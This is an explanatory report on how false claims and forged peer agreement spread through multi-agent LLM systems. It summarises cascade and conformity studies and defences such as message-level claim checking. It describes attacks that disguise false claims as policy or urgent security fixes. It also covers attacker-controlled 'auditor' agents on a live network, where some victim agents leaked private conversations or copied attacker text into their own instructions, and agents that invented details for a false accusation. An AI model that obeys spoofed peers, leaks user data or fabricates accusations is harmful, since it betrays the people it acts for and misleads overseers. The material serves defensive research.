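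The calculation treats the three peers as separate influences, but copies of one answer are not separate. The graph also has only one arrow from the reader to the orchestrator, however many approvals the reader writes. If Sybil identities make a message more persuasive, the model would need a higher *β* on that arrow to represent the effect. Xie and colleagues tested single false claims rather than forged groups of peers, so their results mostly concern what happens after the first agent has accepted a claim.

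The equation implies that a small error will grow at first if *βρ*(*A*) is greater than *δ*. The matrix *A* records which agents read which, and *ρ*(*A*), its spectral radius, measures how strongly the connections can multiply an error over repeated rounds. When four agents all read one another, *ρ*(*A*) is 3. For such a group in AutoGen, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.26 and *δ* at 0.10. Since 0.26 × 3 = 0.78, which is greater than 0.10, the model predicts that the error will grow at first.

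For a one-way chain, *ρ*(*A*) is zero, so the criterion never predicts growth. Yet chains were among the systems in which false claims spread most reliably, because an error only needs to pass from each agent to the next once to reach the end. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio of *βρ*(*A*) to *δ* as a heuristic for early analysis and do not claim that it predicts a system's actual risk.

They identify three weaknesses in the six frameworks they tested: LangChain, MetaGPT, AutoGen, Camel, CrewAI and LangGraph. The first is *cascade amplification*, in which a small error spreads through most of the group. They put an outdated notice about a moved data source in the system instructions of one agent, usually the first. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in LangChain an average of 89.2% did. Some of these teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably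 stop the spread. System instructions carry unusual authority, so a claim from an ordinary peer might not spread as far.

The second weakness, *topological fragility*, is that how far an error spreads depends on where it begins. In CrewAI and LangGraph, a coordinator exchanges messages with the other agents. An error planted in the coordinator reached every agent in both frameworks. When the error began with an ordinary worker, it reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. For the invoice company, a false approval is much more dangerous if the orchestrator accepts and repeats it than if it stays with one worker.

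Xie and colleagues call the third weakness *consensus inertia*, meaning that an error becomes harder to correct as later work builds on it. Their evidence for this one is more limited. When they intervened at the second step, the system had produced an average of one round of contaminated work, and by the sixth step it had produced 3.9. This shows that a late intervention leaves more work to correct, but not that agents become less willing to accept the correction.

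In a separate experiment, the attacker could send only one ordinary message containing a false claim and had no access to system instructions. An attack succeeded if the final output contained or relied on the claim. When the attacker stated the claim plainly, it succeeded in fewer than 12% of runs in almost every setting, with a high of 46.7% on mathematics problems in MetaGPT. Presenting the same claim as company policy or an urgent security fix raised success to between 76.7% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI, where it ranged from 31.7% to 51.7%. The attacker invented no extra peers, so claimed authority alone can make a large difference. This fits Cui and Du's explanation of their six-agent result, which is that a claim of wide expert support kept the attack effective.

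A central coordinator is not a general defence, despite CrewAI's lower figures. LangGraph also used one, and the attack succeeded there in at least 98% of runs with either disguise. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, which used different tasks and attacks, CrewAI refused fewer attacks than AutoGen. A framework's overall layout is therefore a weaker guide to its safety than how its agents use what they receive.

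### Checking claims as they pass

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that inspects each message between agents before delivery. It uses GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to divide the message into separate claims, then compares each claim with a *lineage graph*, a record of earlier claims, their sources and the links between them. Claims that follow from confirmed entries pass through. If a claim contradicts a confirmed entry, the defence returns the message to its author with the evidence and a request for a correction.

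Many claims fall into neither group. The fastest setting, Speed, forwards these claims with a warning. A balanced setting checks those from influential agents, and a strict setting checks them all against a knowledge base the researchers built. In tests on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, the final output avoided the false claim in 89% of runs with Speed and 94% with the strict setting. When each agent instead reviewed its own message before sending it, the figure was 32%. For each task completed safely, the strict setting used about 57,600 tokens, compared with 21,200 for Speed and 12,700 for self-review.

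The ability to stop a message was essential. With no defence, only 2.2% of runs avoided the false claim. A version that looked for errors but could not block or return messages raised this to 3.1%, although it used many more tokens. AGrail, a guardrail that checks whole messages, kept the false claim out of 79% of final outputs, but it blocked so much that only 11% of runs ended with an output that was both clean and usable.

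The defence slowed the spread of the false claim but did not eliminate the risk. In the AutoGen group, the Speed setting lowered the estimated *β* from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents relying on the claim at the end of the run fell from 76% to 17%. However, with *δ* estimated at zero, *βρ*(*A*) was 0.15, still above the threshold. By the model's criterion, the claim could have spread further in a longer run.

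A forged approval would be hard for this design to catch. Suppose the reader writes that the checker has approved a new invoice. Unless the lineage graph already holds a conflicting entry, the claim is only uncertain, and the Speed setting would forward it with a warning. The strict setting could expose the forgery only if the verification step had access to what the checker actually did. A knowledge base about invoices or suppliers would not contain that information.

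### Several accounts, one attacker

An attacker who can register several accounts can give each false peer its own account instead of writing them all into one message. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-generation models. They posted in a public forum, sent direct messages and kept a persistent memory of their interactions.

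In one test, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the same victim about an invented audit and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. A victim that tried to verify the request would therefore ask another account under the attacker's control. The attacker also varied the wording and timing to make the messages look unrelated.

Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds, then named five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised the conversations. Another added text from the attacker to its own system instructions. Others refused, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research does not report a success rate or break down the responses by model, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often.

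A second test produced false support with almost no invented identities. The attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another, then encouraged a few more to comment and vote for the post. The post eventually drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The original poster wrote 108 of the comments, and other agents made up supporting details, such as a claim that the accused had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the discussion a witch hunt, and its comment received more downvotes than upvotes.

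Each of those 299 comments would appear in the log under its real author, so the discussion was not a fabricated transcript in the strict sense. But none of the 42 agents had witnessed the alleged behaviour, because the attacker had invented it. Counting agents instead of comments would stop one participant's 108 posts from inflating the total, but it would still greatly overstate the evidence.

Microsoft later noted that, in a separate marketplace simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection attacks that worked on smaller models, including GPT-4o. On the live network, even GPT-5 struggled with malicious messages. These results suggest that resistance to injection in one environment may not carry over to a network of persuasive peers. They can't be used to rank the models, because the two settings used different attacks.

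The three false auditors also show a limit of authenticating senders. Each account was properly registered, and the platform could correctly identify it as the author of its messages. A program that counted approvals by authenticated sender would stop the reader's forgery, but it would treat these three accounts as independent unless it also had evidence that one person controlled them.

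## How far scripted agreement moves a model's answer

The three false auditors on Microsoft's platform helped the attacker because they looked like independent sources. Independent agreement is strong evidence, so a model is not necessarily wrong to change its answer when several peers contradict it.

### When agreement is evidence

If each peer answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, then a peer says "yes" with probability 0.8 when the true answer is yes and 0.2 when it is no. The *likelihood ratio* of one "yes" is therefore 0.8/0.2 = 4, so hearing it multiplies the odds of yes by four. If six peers reach "yes" independently, the odds are multiplied by 4⁶, or 4,096.

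Suppose the reader has already worked out "no" and, like each of its peers, is right 80% of the time, so it starts with odds of 4 to 1 against "yes". If six independent peers say "yes", the odds become 1,024 to 1 in favour, and the reader should change its answer. If one peer wrote all six messages, together they multiply the odds by only 4, which makes them even. If an attacker wrote the messages and would have done so whatever the truth, they don't change the odds, and the reader should keep its answer.

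All six messages could read the same in each case, so their value depends on who wrote them. Even a small doubt about this matters. Let *ε* be the probability that the transcript comes from an attacker who always writes six yeses. The ratio becomes

[(1 − *ε*)0.8⁶ + *ε*] / [(1 − *ε*)0.2⁶ + *ε*].

Suppose six peers independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with 80% accuracy, and all give the same answer. If the transcript is certain to be real, their agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 4,096. If there is a 1% chance that the transcript was scripted to show that answer whether or not it is correct, the factor falls to about 27. At a 10% chance, it is about 3.4, which is less than the factor of 4 from one trustworthy peer.

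Honest agents can also fall short of 4,096, because they may share training data or have read one another's answers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) point out in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that an agent that adopts the majority's answer adds a vote but no evidence.

### Four scripted assistants

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured how 23 open-weight models respond when all the agreement is invented. Each model first answered a question alone, then received it again, usually with scripted one-line answers attributed to four "other AI assistants". The second prompt did not include the model's first answer.

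The researchers used 14,042 questions from MMLU and 427 difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA. They also used SimpleQA, which has 4,326 factual questions that call for a short answer without listed options. In the main tests, the models had to answer without reasoning first.

The table gives the share of initially correct answers that models replaced with the peers' wrong answer, averaged over the 23 models.

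| What the peers wrote | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one correct | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong, stated plainly | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, claiming certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

When models changed their answers, they usually adopted the one their peers had given. With four wrong peers, models switched to the peers' option for 83.6% of the MMLU answers they abandoned, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On SimpleQA, they replaced 87.9% of abandoned answers with an exact copy of the peers' text.

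When one of four peers gave the correct answer instead of the shared wrong one, conformity fell by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU and about 16 on SimpleQA. This also reduced the wrong majority from four to three, which could explain some of the drop. But when the fourth peer gave a different wrong answer, models kept only 1.5 points more of their correct MMLU answers, a change that could be chance. Disagreement alone therefore had little effect, and most of the drop in conformity probably came from seeing the right answer.

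A dissenter does not always reduce conformity. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven scripted peers, with labels that put each peer in the model's own group or another one. When the whole majority belonged to the model's group, conformity was 16.7% without a dissenter and 16.4% with a correct dissenter from the same group. One dissenter among seven peers may have less influence than one among four, and the labels may also have changed how the models interpreted the dissenter's answer.

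On every dataset, claims of certainty made the peers less persuasive to at least 21 of the 23 models. This complicates the explanation of Cui and Du's attack, whose closing message claimed both wide support and complete confidence. If the same pattern holds in their debates, the claim of support made the attack persuasive, and the claim of confidence may have weakened it.

Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat a stated reason as evidence, but their data support this only weakly. The reason was a stock phrase about the answer matching the standard interpretation, with no information about the question itself. Adding it raised average conformity on MMLU by only 2.1 points, and raised conformity in just 14 of the 23 models. The test doesn't show how models would respond to a detailed argument.

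### Knowledge matters more than size

Models varied very widely around these averages. When four peers gave wrong answers on MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up 1.8% of its correct answers and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat gave up 83.7%. Models that scored better when answering alone conformed less, with a correlation of −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA. Hussain and Nielbo found no clear relation between conformity and size, measured by active parameters (those a model uses for each token), which ranged from 2.4 billion to 70 billion.

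The pattern was stronger across subjects. When all 23 models' results were averaged for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, accuracy and conformity had a correlation of −0.92, meaning that models conformed less in subjects where they were more accurate. On SimpleQA, however, a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its conformity. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, which conformed least on both multiple-choice sets, abandoned 63.0% of its correct SimpleQA answers. Hussain and Nielbo's explanation is that knowing many facts does not help a model check any particular one.

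Part of the conformity on multiple-choice questions comes from models giving up lucky guesses, which is reasonable when four peers disagree. The models averaged 36.9% on GPQA. A model that could reliably answer 16% of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest would score about the same, and 57% of its correct answers would be guesses.

To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at correct answers that a model had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. This filter may remove answers that a model knew but gave up easily, so the lower figures could understate how often peers overturn answers a model knows.

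### Why standing firm has a cost

Hussain and Nielbo used two measures because a model that never changes its answer is immune to fabricated peers but also can't learn from real ones. *Resistance* is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps when all its peers give the same wrong answer. *Receptivity* is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when all its peers give the right one.

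With no special instruction, Resistance was 74.9% on MMLU, 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA. Receptivity showed the opposite pattern, at 59.6%, 70.0% and 94.3%. Models relied on their peers most where their own knowledge was weakest, which is sensible if the peers are honest.

The paper then tests six ways to make models resist peers' wrong answers, four from earlier work and two new ones. Each table entry gives the change in Resistance, then the change in Receptivity, in percentage points.

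| Method | What it changes | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | One peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | The model should ignore how peers framed their answers | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | The model should act as a confident, independent expert | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
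| Reflection | The model should reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | The model should change its answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning-first | The model works through the question before answering | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

None of the first five methods raised both measures on any dataset. On a graph of Resistance against Receptivity, their results and the no-intervention result lie close to a downward-sloping line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a *frontier*. The line accounts for 80% to 90% of the variation among these six points, depending on the dataset. Even Anchored Reconsideration, which the researchers designed to avoid the trade-off, fell on the line.

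The trade-off arises because right and wrong peers can send identical messages. Suppose a model changes its answer whenever its confidence is below some threshold. An instruction to stand firm lowers the threshold without adding information about which answers are correct, so the model keeps more of its correct answers and more of its wrong ones.

Whether Reflection improves accuracy depends on how often the peers are wrong. Among the questions on which a unanimous group contradicts a model and one side is right, suppose the model is right on *w* and the group on *c*. On MMLU, Reflection saves 0.079*w* correct answers and loses 0.153*c* corrections, so it improves accuracy only if *w* is more than about twice *c*. With honest peers of similar ability, the group would usually be right more often than the model, and Reflection would do harm. If an attacker had written every transcript to mislead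 the model, *c* would be zero and Reflection could only help. A designer needs to know which situation applies to choose the right instruction.

Training may improve how models handle persuasion where instructions cannot. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that models trained on both harmful and helpful persuasion handled both better, while training only in resistance made models worse at accepting corrections. That work used older models. Hussain and Nielbo retrained no models, so their results do not rule out such gains.

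### Where reasoning improved both

Reasoning-first was the only method that raised both average Resistance and average Receptivity on any dataset. Its gains on MMLU as a whole could be due to chance, but they were larger in subjects where a model can work out the answer. Hussain and Nielbo split MMLU into 20 such subjects, including mathematics, physics and formal logic, and 37 that mostly require recall. In the first group, reasoning first raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6. In the recall subjects, Resistance rose by 0.9 points and Receptivity fell by 1.3, but neither change was clearly different from zero.

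A derivation gives the model evidence, independent of its peers, for either keeping its first answer or switching to the group's. This works only when the model can complete the derivation correctly. On GPQA, where an expert could work out many of the questions but these models usually could not, reasoning raised Resistance by 4.7 points and lowered Receptivity by 10. The result was similar on SimpleQA, where there is little to derive.

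The researchers divided the subjects into two groups after seeing the overall pattern, which makes a chance finding more likely. A rater who knew only the written criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, and the difference appeared again when the researchers split the subjects into halves. Both checks used the same models and questions, so they cannot replace a new test. The size of the gain in Receptivity is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

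In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, reasoning cut conformity to unlabelled wrong peers from 13.3% to 6.7%. They scored only questions the model had first answered correctly, so the result measures only Resistance and cannot show whether the models also became less willing to accept corrections.

An orchestrator in the invoice system could check by reasoning whether an invoice matches a purchase order, if both documents are in its context. But it could not work out whether the accountant has approved the payment, because that is a fact about the system's history. The approval question is much closer to a SimpleQA question than to a calculation.

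### Misleading a model and correcting it

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) compared the harm from agreement on a wrong answer with the benefit of agreement on the correct one. They gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read six scripted responses labelled with ordinary first names, and answered again with its first answer still in the conversation.

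The researchers measured the *harmful revision rate*, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, and the *beneficial revision rate*, the share of initially wrong answers that became correct. They compared unanimous groups of six peers with a mixed group, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The harmful revision rate was 15.6% with the mixed group and 62.9% when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer. The beneficial revision rate rose less, from 32.7% with the mixed group to 51.5% when all six gave the correct answer. The odds ratios comparing unanimous with mixed groups were 28.5 for harmful revision and 5.2 for beneficial revision.

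Part of this asymmetry comes from the choice of baseline. In the mixed group, the right answer already had three supporters and each wrong answer had only one. Making the group unanimous therefore added three votes for the right answer, but at least five for a wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, adopting the wrong answer in 95.5% of harmful cases and the right one in 98.2% of beneficial cases. Yet its harmful revision rose by 91.4 points over the baseline and its beneficial revision by 42.6, because the mixed group had already led it to correct many of its mistakes.

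The questions also differed in difficulty, because harmful revision involves questions the model could answer alone and beneficial revision involves those it could not. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an answer with no explanation may not be enough to help a model with a question it failed.

Hussain and Nielbo found the opposite pattern in absolute terms. On MMLU, four correct peers fixed 59.6% of wrong answers, while four wrong peers overturned 22.8% of correct ones. Correction was also more common on GPQA and SimpleQA. Their models were larger and did not see their own first answers, and either factor might explain the difference. The evidence does not support a general rule that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but both experiments show that a unanimous wrong group can overturn a large share of correct answers.

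A false consensus also affects models that were already wrong. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to the wrong answer that all six peers gave, compared with 20.7% that changed to another wrong answer under the mixed group. Agents that start with different mistakes can therefore converge on the same one, which then looks like independent agreement to the next reader.

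Titles such as "research director" had a smaller effect. In the mixed group, giving one peer a title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6%. When the number of titled peers rose from one to five out of six, models became about 30 percentage points more likely to move to the answer those peers supported, whether it was right or wrong. This increase does not isolate the effect of titles, because all the titled peers supported one answer and all the others opposed it, so support for that answer also grew from a minority of one to a majority of five.

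Asking these models to reason step by step reduced harmful revision under six wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also reduced beneficial revision under six correct peers from 52.7% to 32.5%. The models had written out their reasoning before they saw the peers' answers, and when it supported a wrong answer, they often stuck with it. Asking them to reflect after they had revised had a similar effect, with harmful revision at 41.2% and beneficial revision at 33.4%. Reflection reversed 47.9% of harmful revisions and 29.8% of beneficial ones, so the models could partly distinguish the two but still lost many good corrections.

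### A filter that needs the right answer

In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) explains why software that reviews a model's revisions faces the same problem. Hu also worked on the study by Qu and colleagues and used the same four models for the main tests, so the two studies are not fully independent.

To block harmful revisions and allow beneficial ones, a filter would have to determine whether the model's first answer was correct, because a revision is harmful exactly when that answer was right. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly explained why an ice cube melts in someone's hand, then switched to its peers' reversed explanation. A filter could have caught the error only by recognising that heat had moved from the hand to the ice.

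Hu measured this ability with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Hu found values between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families, using signals such as the model's stated confidence and the probabilities it assigned to its answers. These signals are informative, but a filter based on them will make many mistakes.

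More elaborate filters did not remove the limit. One blocked about 95% of harmful revisions, but it also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.81 to 0.83, while one that read the model's written explanation for changing its answer scored 0.46, about the same as guessing. Such explanations may therefore be of very little use to an auditor judging whether an agent should have changed its answer.

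Hu also altered the activations, pushing them along a direction associated with correct answers. Moderate pushes changed how often models revised their answers but affected harmful and beneficial revisions almost equally. The strongest push in Qwen2.5-3B was more selective, reducing harmful revisions by 63 percentage points, but it also reduced beneficial ones by 30. Llama-3.1-8B showed no comparable effect.

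The limit applies to filters that rely on what the model already knows. A calculator, a database, an independent check of the invoice or a log can supply new information. If the log has no record of the checker running, software can discard the checker's supposed approval without knowing whether the invoice is valid. The discarded forgery might occasionally be true, but the system loses no evidence. If an attacker writes "approved" regardless of the facts, the message is equally likely whether or not the invoice is valid, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

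Even without such a check, a designer can avoid presenting a panel as unanimous when it isn't. In Hu's tests, panels that unanimously gave a wrong answer led to about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as mixed panels.

### What the scripts leave out

Scripted peers let researchers control exactly what each model reads, but they cannot respond as real agents can, by explaining their answers, considering objections or changing their minds. Hussain and Nielbo also used only one wording for each condition and did not test a prompt that repeated the wrong answer without attributing it to peers. Some of the effect they measured may therefore come from the repeated text. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that most conformity remains when the speakers are removed.

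Hussain and Nielbo's models also had only one chance to respond to the peers. In a second exchange, an agent might recover, or it might see the same false answer again, now repeated by peers that have accepted it. The study's percentages apply to a single reading and do not predict how a long conversation will end.

All the models in these experiments were open-weight, and most were probably smaller than the strongest commercial systems. Hussain and Nielbo found no effect of size up to 70 billion parameters, but that is weak evidence about much larger models with different training. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (October 2026), Rajasekaran and Vasileiou reported that scripted agreement also moved six frontier models, by up to 49 percentage points on average towards words they already favoured, but by almost nothing towards words with a very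 different meaning.

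## How much the effect depends on a named speaker

A false approval on the message bus combines a sender's name with a claim. An orchestrator that reads "checker: approved" may be relying on the checker's role, or it may be repeating an answer just because it appears in the context. The difference matters for defence because software can verify a name much more easily than a claim. Most experiments with scripted peers cannot separate these two effects, since each added peer also adds another copy of the wrong answer.

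### The same answer without a speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu presented models with a wrong answer without attributing it to peers. They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. In each trial, the model first saw only the question and the options, and the researchers recorded the option it rated most probable. They then added this answer to the conversation, inserted a block of text and asked the question again. In the main test, the block had six lines, all asserting whichever wrong option the model had rated most probable. The models always gave their most probable answer, with no random sampling, so any change came from the added text rather than chance.

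If *t* is the correct option and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the first and second answers, the harmful revision rate is

HRR = P(*a*₁ ≠ *t* | *a*₀ = *t*).

| What the model read before answering again | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders that named no answer | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
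| The wrong answer from named people, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The rate was 12.9 percentage points higher with the expert panel than with text that had no speaker. Most of that increase seems to come from the sentence introducing the panel. On questions where the model's first answer had a probability below 0.9, the word "Expert" alone added 1.9 points and the introduction added another 8.8.

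Plain labels such as "Person 1" lowered the average rate, although they raised it for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The rate fell for the other four models, with the largest drop in Qwen2.5-7B, from 91.8% to 60.9%. An attacker who adds such a label to a false answer may therefore make it less persuasive.

Some of the 66.5% reflects general disruption, because the measure counts a change to any wrong option. When all six lines stated the correct answer, models that had already chosen it still switched to a wrong one 25.7% of the time. Gemma-2-9B switched away from correct answers more often when the lines were split evenly between right and wrong (57.9%) than when all six were wrong (42.0%). Most harmful changes were still to the inserted answer, whose average probability in those cases rose from 0.06 to about 0.85.

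### What the inserted text has to contain

The exact wording mattered little. When Hu and Qu phrased each of the six lines differently, the harmful revision rate was 65.9%. When the lines asserted a randomly chosen wrong option instead of the model's most likely mistake, it was 60.7%. But when the lines named an option that did not exist, such as E in a question with options A to D, the rate was 15.2%, lower than with neutral reminders. The lines had to name an available option to have their effect, so the models were not copying just any letter they saw.

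The results were less clear when two models answered in their own words, without seeing the options, and another model judged whether each answer was right. The harmful revision rate was 75.4%, higher than in the main test, but this was only 26.5 points above the rate for a simple request to double-check, compared with 56.2 points in the multiple-choice test. The request to double-check must therefore have overturned about 49% of correct answers by itself. The expert panel's advantage also shrank to 2.1 points, so its influence may depend partly on the multiple-choice format.

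The false answer also overturned correct answers when it was not attributed to a person or an agent. Presented as a retrieved reference, it overturned 80.4% of correct answers, about as many as the expert panel did. It overturned 74.8% when it appeared on an unknown webpage and 67.7% when it appeared in a corrupted log. A system that removes false peer messages from its bus could therefore still receive the same answer through a document.

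A further test began each of six identical lines with a short description of its source. With Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful revision rate was 98.7% when the source was an expert, 91.5% for a person, 85.3% for a database and 97.0% with no source. Describing the text as an unrelated random string lowered the rate to 52.0%. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat an asserted answer as evidence and weight it according to how its source is described. A warning about unverified text might therefore help, although the models still abandoned about half of their correct answers even with the random-string label.

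### One line against six speakers

Cui and Du's attack on debates relied on one agent repeating an answer as if several peers had reached it. To find out what the extra copies contribute, Hu and Qu varied the number of lines, either repeating the same line without a speaker or attributing each line to a different named speaker. The table gives the harmful revision rates for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

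| How the wrong answer appeared | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line, no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

A single line with no named speaker had the largest effect, and repeating it weakened the effect. Hu and Qu think one line may read as a concise hint, while six identical lines may look like interference. Increasing the number of invented, named speakers from one to three made the wrong answer more persuasive, but in this test it was never as persuasive as the single anonymous line. The increase with more speakers agrees with Hussain and Nielbo's finding that four wrong peers overturn more correct answers than one.

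These rates are sensitive to details of the prompt. Six identical lines without a speaker overturned 74.7% of correct answers here and 97.0% in the test of source descriptions, although both tests used the same two models and question sets. That 22-point gap is as large as the one between numbered people and the expert panel in the main test, so a single comparison of labels is weak evidence. Hu and Qu warn against comparing absolute rates between their experiments.

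### Confidence after a change

In Hu and Qu's tests, a rule that accepted a changed answer only when the model was confident in it would have let most of these errors through. After a harmful change, the models gave their new answer an average probability of 0.92, and in 77.1% of cases it was above 0.9. High confidence in the first answer also gave little protection. Even when that confidence exceeded 0.99, text with no speaker overturned 52% to 70% of correct answers.

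The researchers then tried *recalibration*, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right. They used temperature scaling, which divides the model's score *z*ₖ for each option by a number *T* before converting the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The top answer never changed, because temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, which leaves the highest score highest. This is true for any model. Temperature scaling can make a model less certain of a wrong answer, but it cannot correct it.

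The models' explanations were not much help either. When asked to justify a harmful change after text with no speaker, they gave reasons about the question itself in 95.0% of cases and said they had reconsidered in 1.4%. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model categorized the explanations, and its labels agreed only moderately with a human check of 60 examples.

### A real message under different labels

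Gong and colleagues examined the same question with newer models and a more realistic task. One agent passed its analysis to another, which also had the source passages needed to answer correctly. The researchers presented the analysis as a teammate's work, as unverified tool output, or without a stated source. On a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the share of correct answers that became wrong did not differ detectably between the labels. The test could rule out differences of more than five percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, but Kimi-K2.6 changed too few answers to support as firm a conclusion.

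Labeling the message as unverified did not protect these models, although labeling it as a random string did help in Hu and Qu's test. This may be because unverified tool output can still be useful, while an unrelated random string should have no bearing on the question. Neither telling the second agent to put the evidence first nor letting it answer before it saw the message reduced the errors.

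Gong and colleagues also tested how much the stated conclusion matters. They took messages that reached the right answer and changed only the final answer and, at most, one sentence stating it, so the rest of the reasoning still pointed to the right answer. On one set of multi-step questions, the edited messages overturned 12 of GPT-4o-mini's 48 correct answers, 13 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 51 and 3 of Kimi-K2.6's 49. On database queries, they overturned only 1 of 113 correct answers across the three models, perhaps because the database's structure gave the models firmer evidence.

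In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to say which of two film directors was from the United States. It noted in its reasoning that the teammate "oddly picks" the director born in Hong Kong, then adopted that choice "for consistency". When DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.6 answered wrongly after reasoning step by step, they nearly always did the same, citing relevant evidence and then siding with the teammate.

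### When the label names a group

A peer's label can influence a model more when it describes the peer's relationship to the model. Soffer and colleagues tested this in their experiment with seven scripted peers. Their 12 models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and worked on nine tasks, including comparing line lengths, recalling facts and solving logic problems. After a model answered a question correctly alone, it saw the question again in a fresh conversation with the peers' answers. *Conformity* was the share of these trials in which the model adopted the peers' wrong answer.

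Conformity was 13.3% with no group labels, 16.7% when all seven peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they all belonged to another group. These figures are averages over three kinds of grouping: an arbitrary division into Blue and Green, AI systems versus humans, and the model's own family versus GPT models.

The meaningless colour labels reduced trust in outsiders the most. Models conformed to a wrong majority 4.2% of the time when it was labelled with the other colour, compared with 6.9% when it was labelled as GPT models and 11.8% when it was labelled as human. The rate for human-labelled majorities did not differ clearly from the 13.3% for unlabelled ones. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may already assume unlabelled participants are human, or that training makes them take human opinions seriously.

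They then replaced one of the seven wrong answers with a correct one. The effect depended on whether the correct peer and the wrong majority belonged to the same group.

| Wrong majority | No correct peer | Correct peer from the model's group | Correct peer from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A correct answer from an outsider made the model more likely to follow its own group's mistake. The outsider's different group may have drawn attention to the majority's shared membership. If an attacker can edit the labels, marking the honest dissenter as an outsider could do more damage than removing the dissent.

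Claims of trustworthiness had a similar effect. Conformity was 19.6% when the wrong majority was labeled safety-aligned or safety-audited, and 6.2% when the labels denied it that status. Conformity was highest, at 35.8%, when the model and the wrong majority both had the credential and the one correct peer lacked it. The credential was an unsupported claim in the prompt, so any agent able to write its own description could have made it.

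Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to unlabelled peers and weakened the group effects. With reasoning, the models conformed to their own group 8.1% of the time and to the other group 5.6% of the time, neither clearly different from the 6.7% rate for unlabelled peers. Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralises the group effects, but their direct comparison of the two groups still shows a gap of about 2.4 points that is unlikely to be chance. Gong and colleagues found that, on the questions that required combining passages, reasoning reduced the influence of planted errors (from 45% to 9% for DeepSeek-V3.2) but did not reliably reduce the influence of the first agent's own mistakes.

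### Telling its own answer from a peer's

In a debate, an agent usually sees its own last answer alongside its peers' answers, with labels showing which is which. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested the effect of removing those labels. Their agents all ran on the same model, and each saw one peer's answer. When the two answers differed, the researchers measured how often the agent switched to the peer's answer and how often it kept its own.

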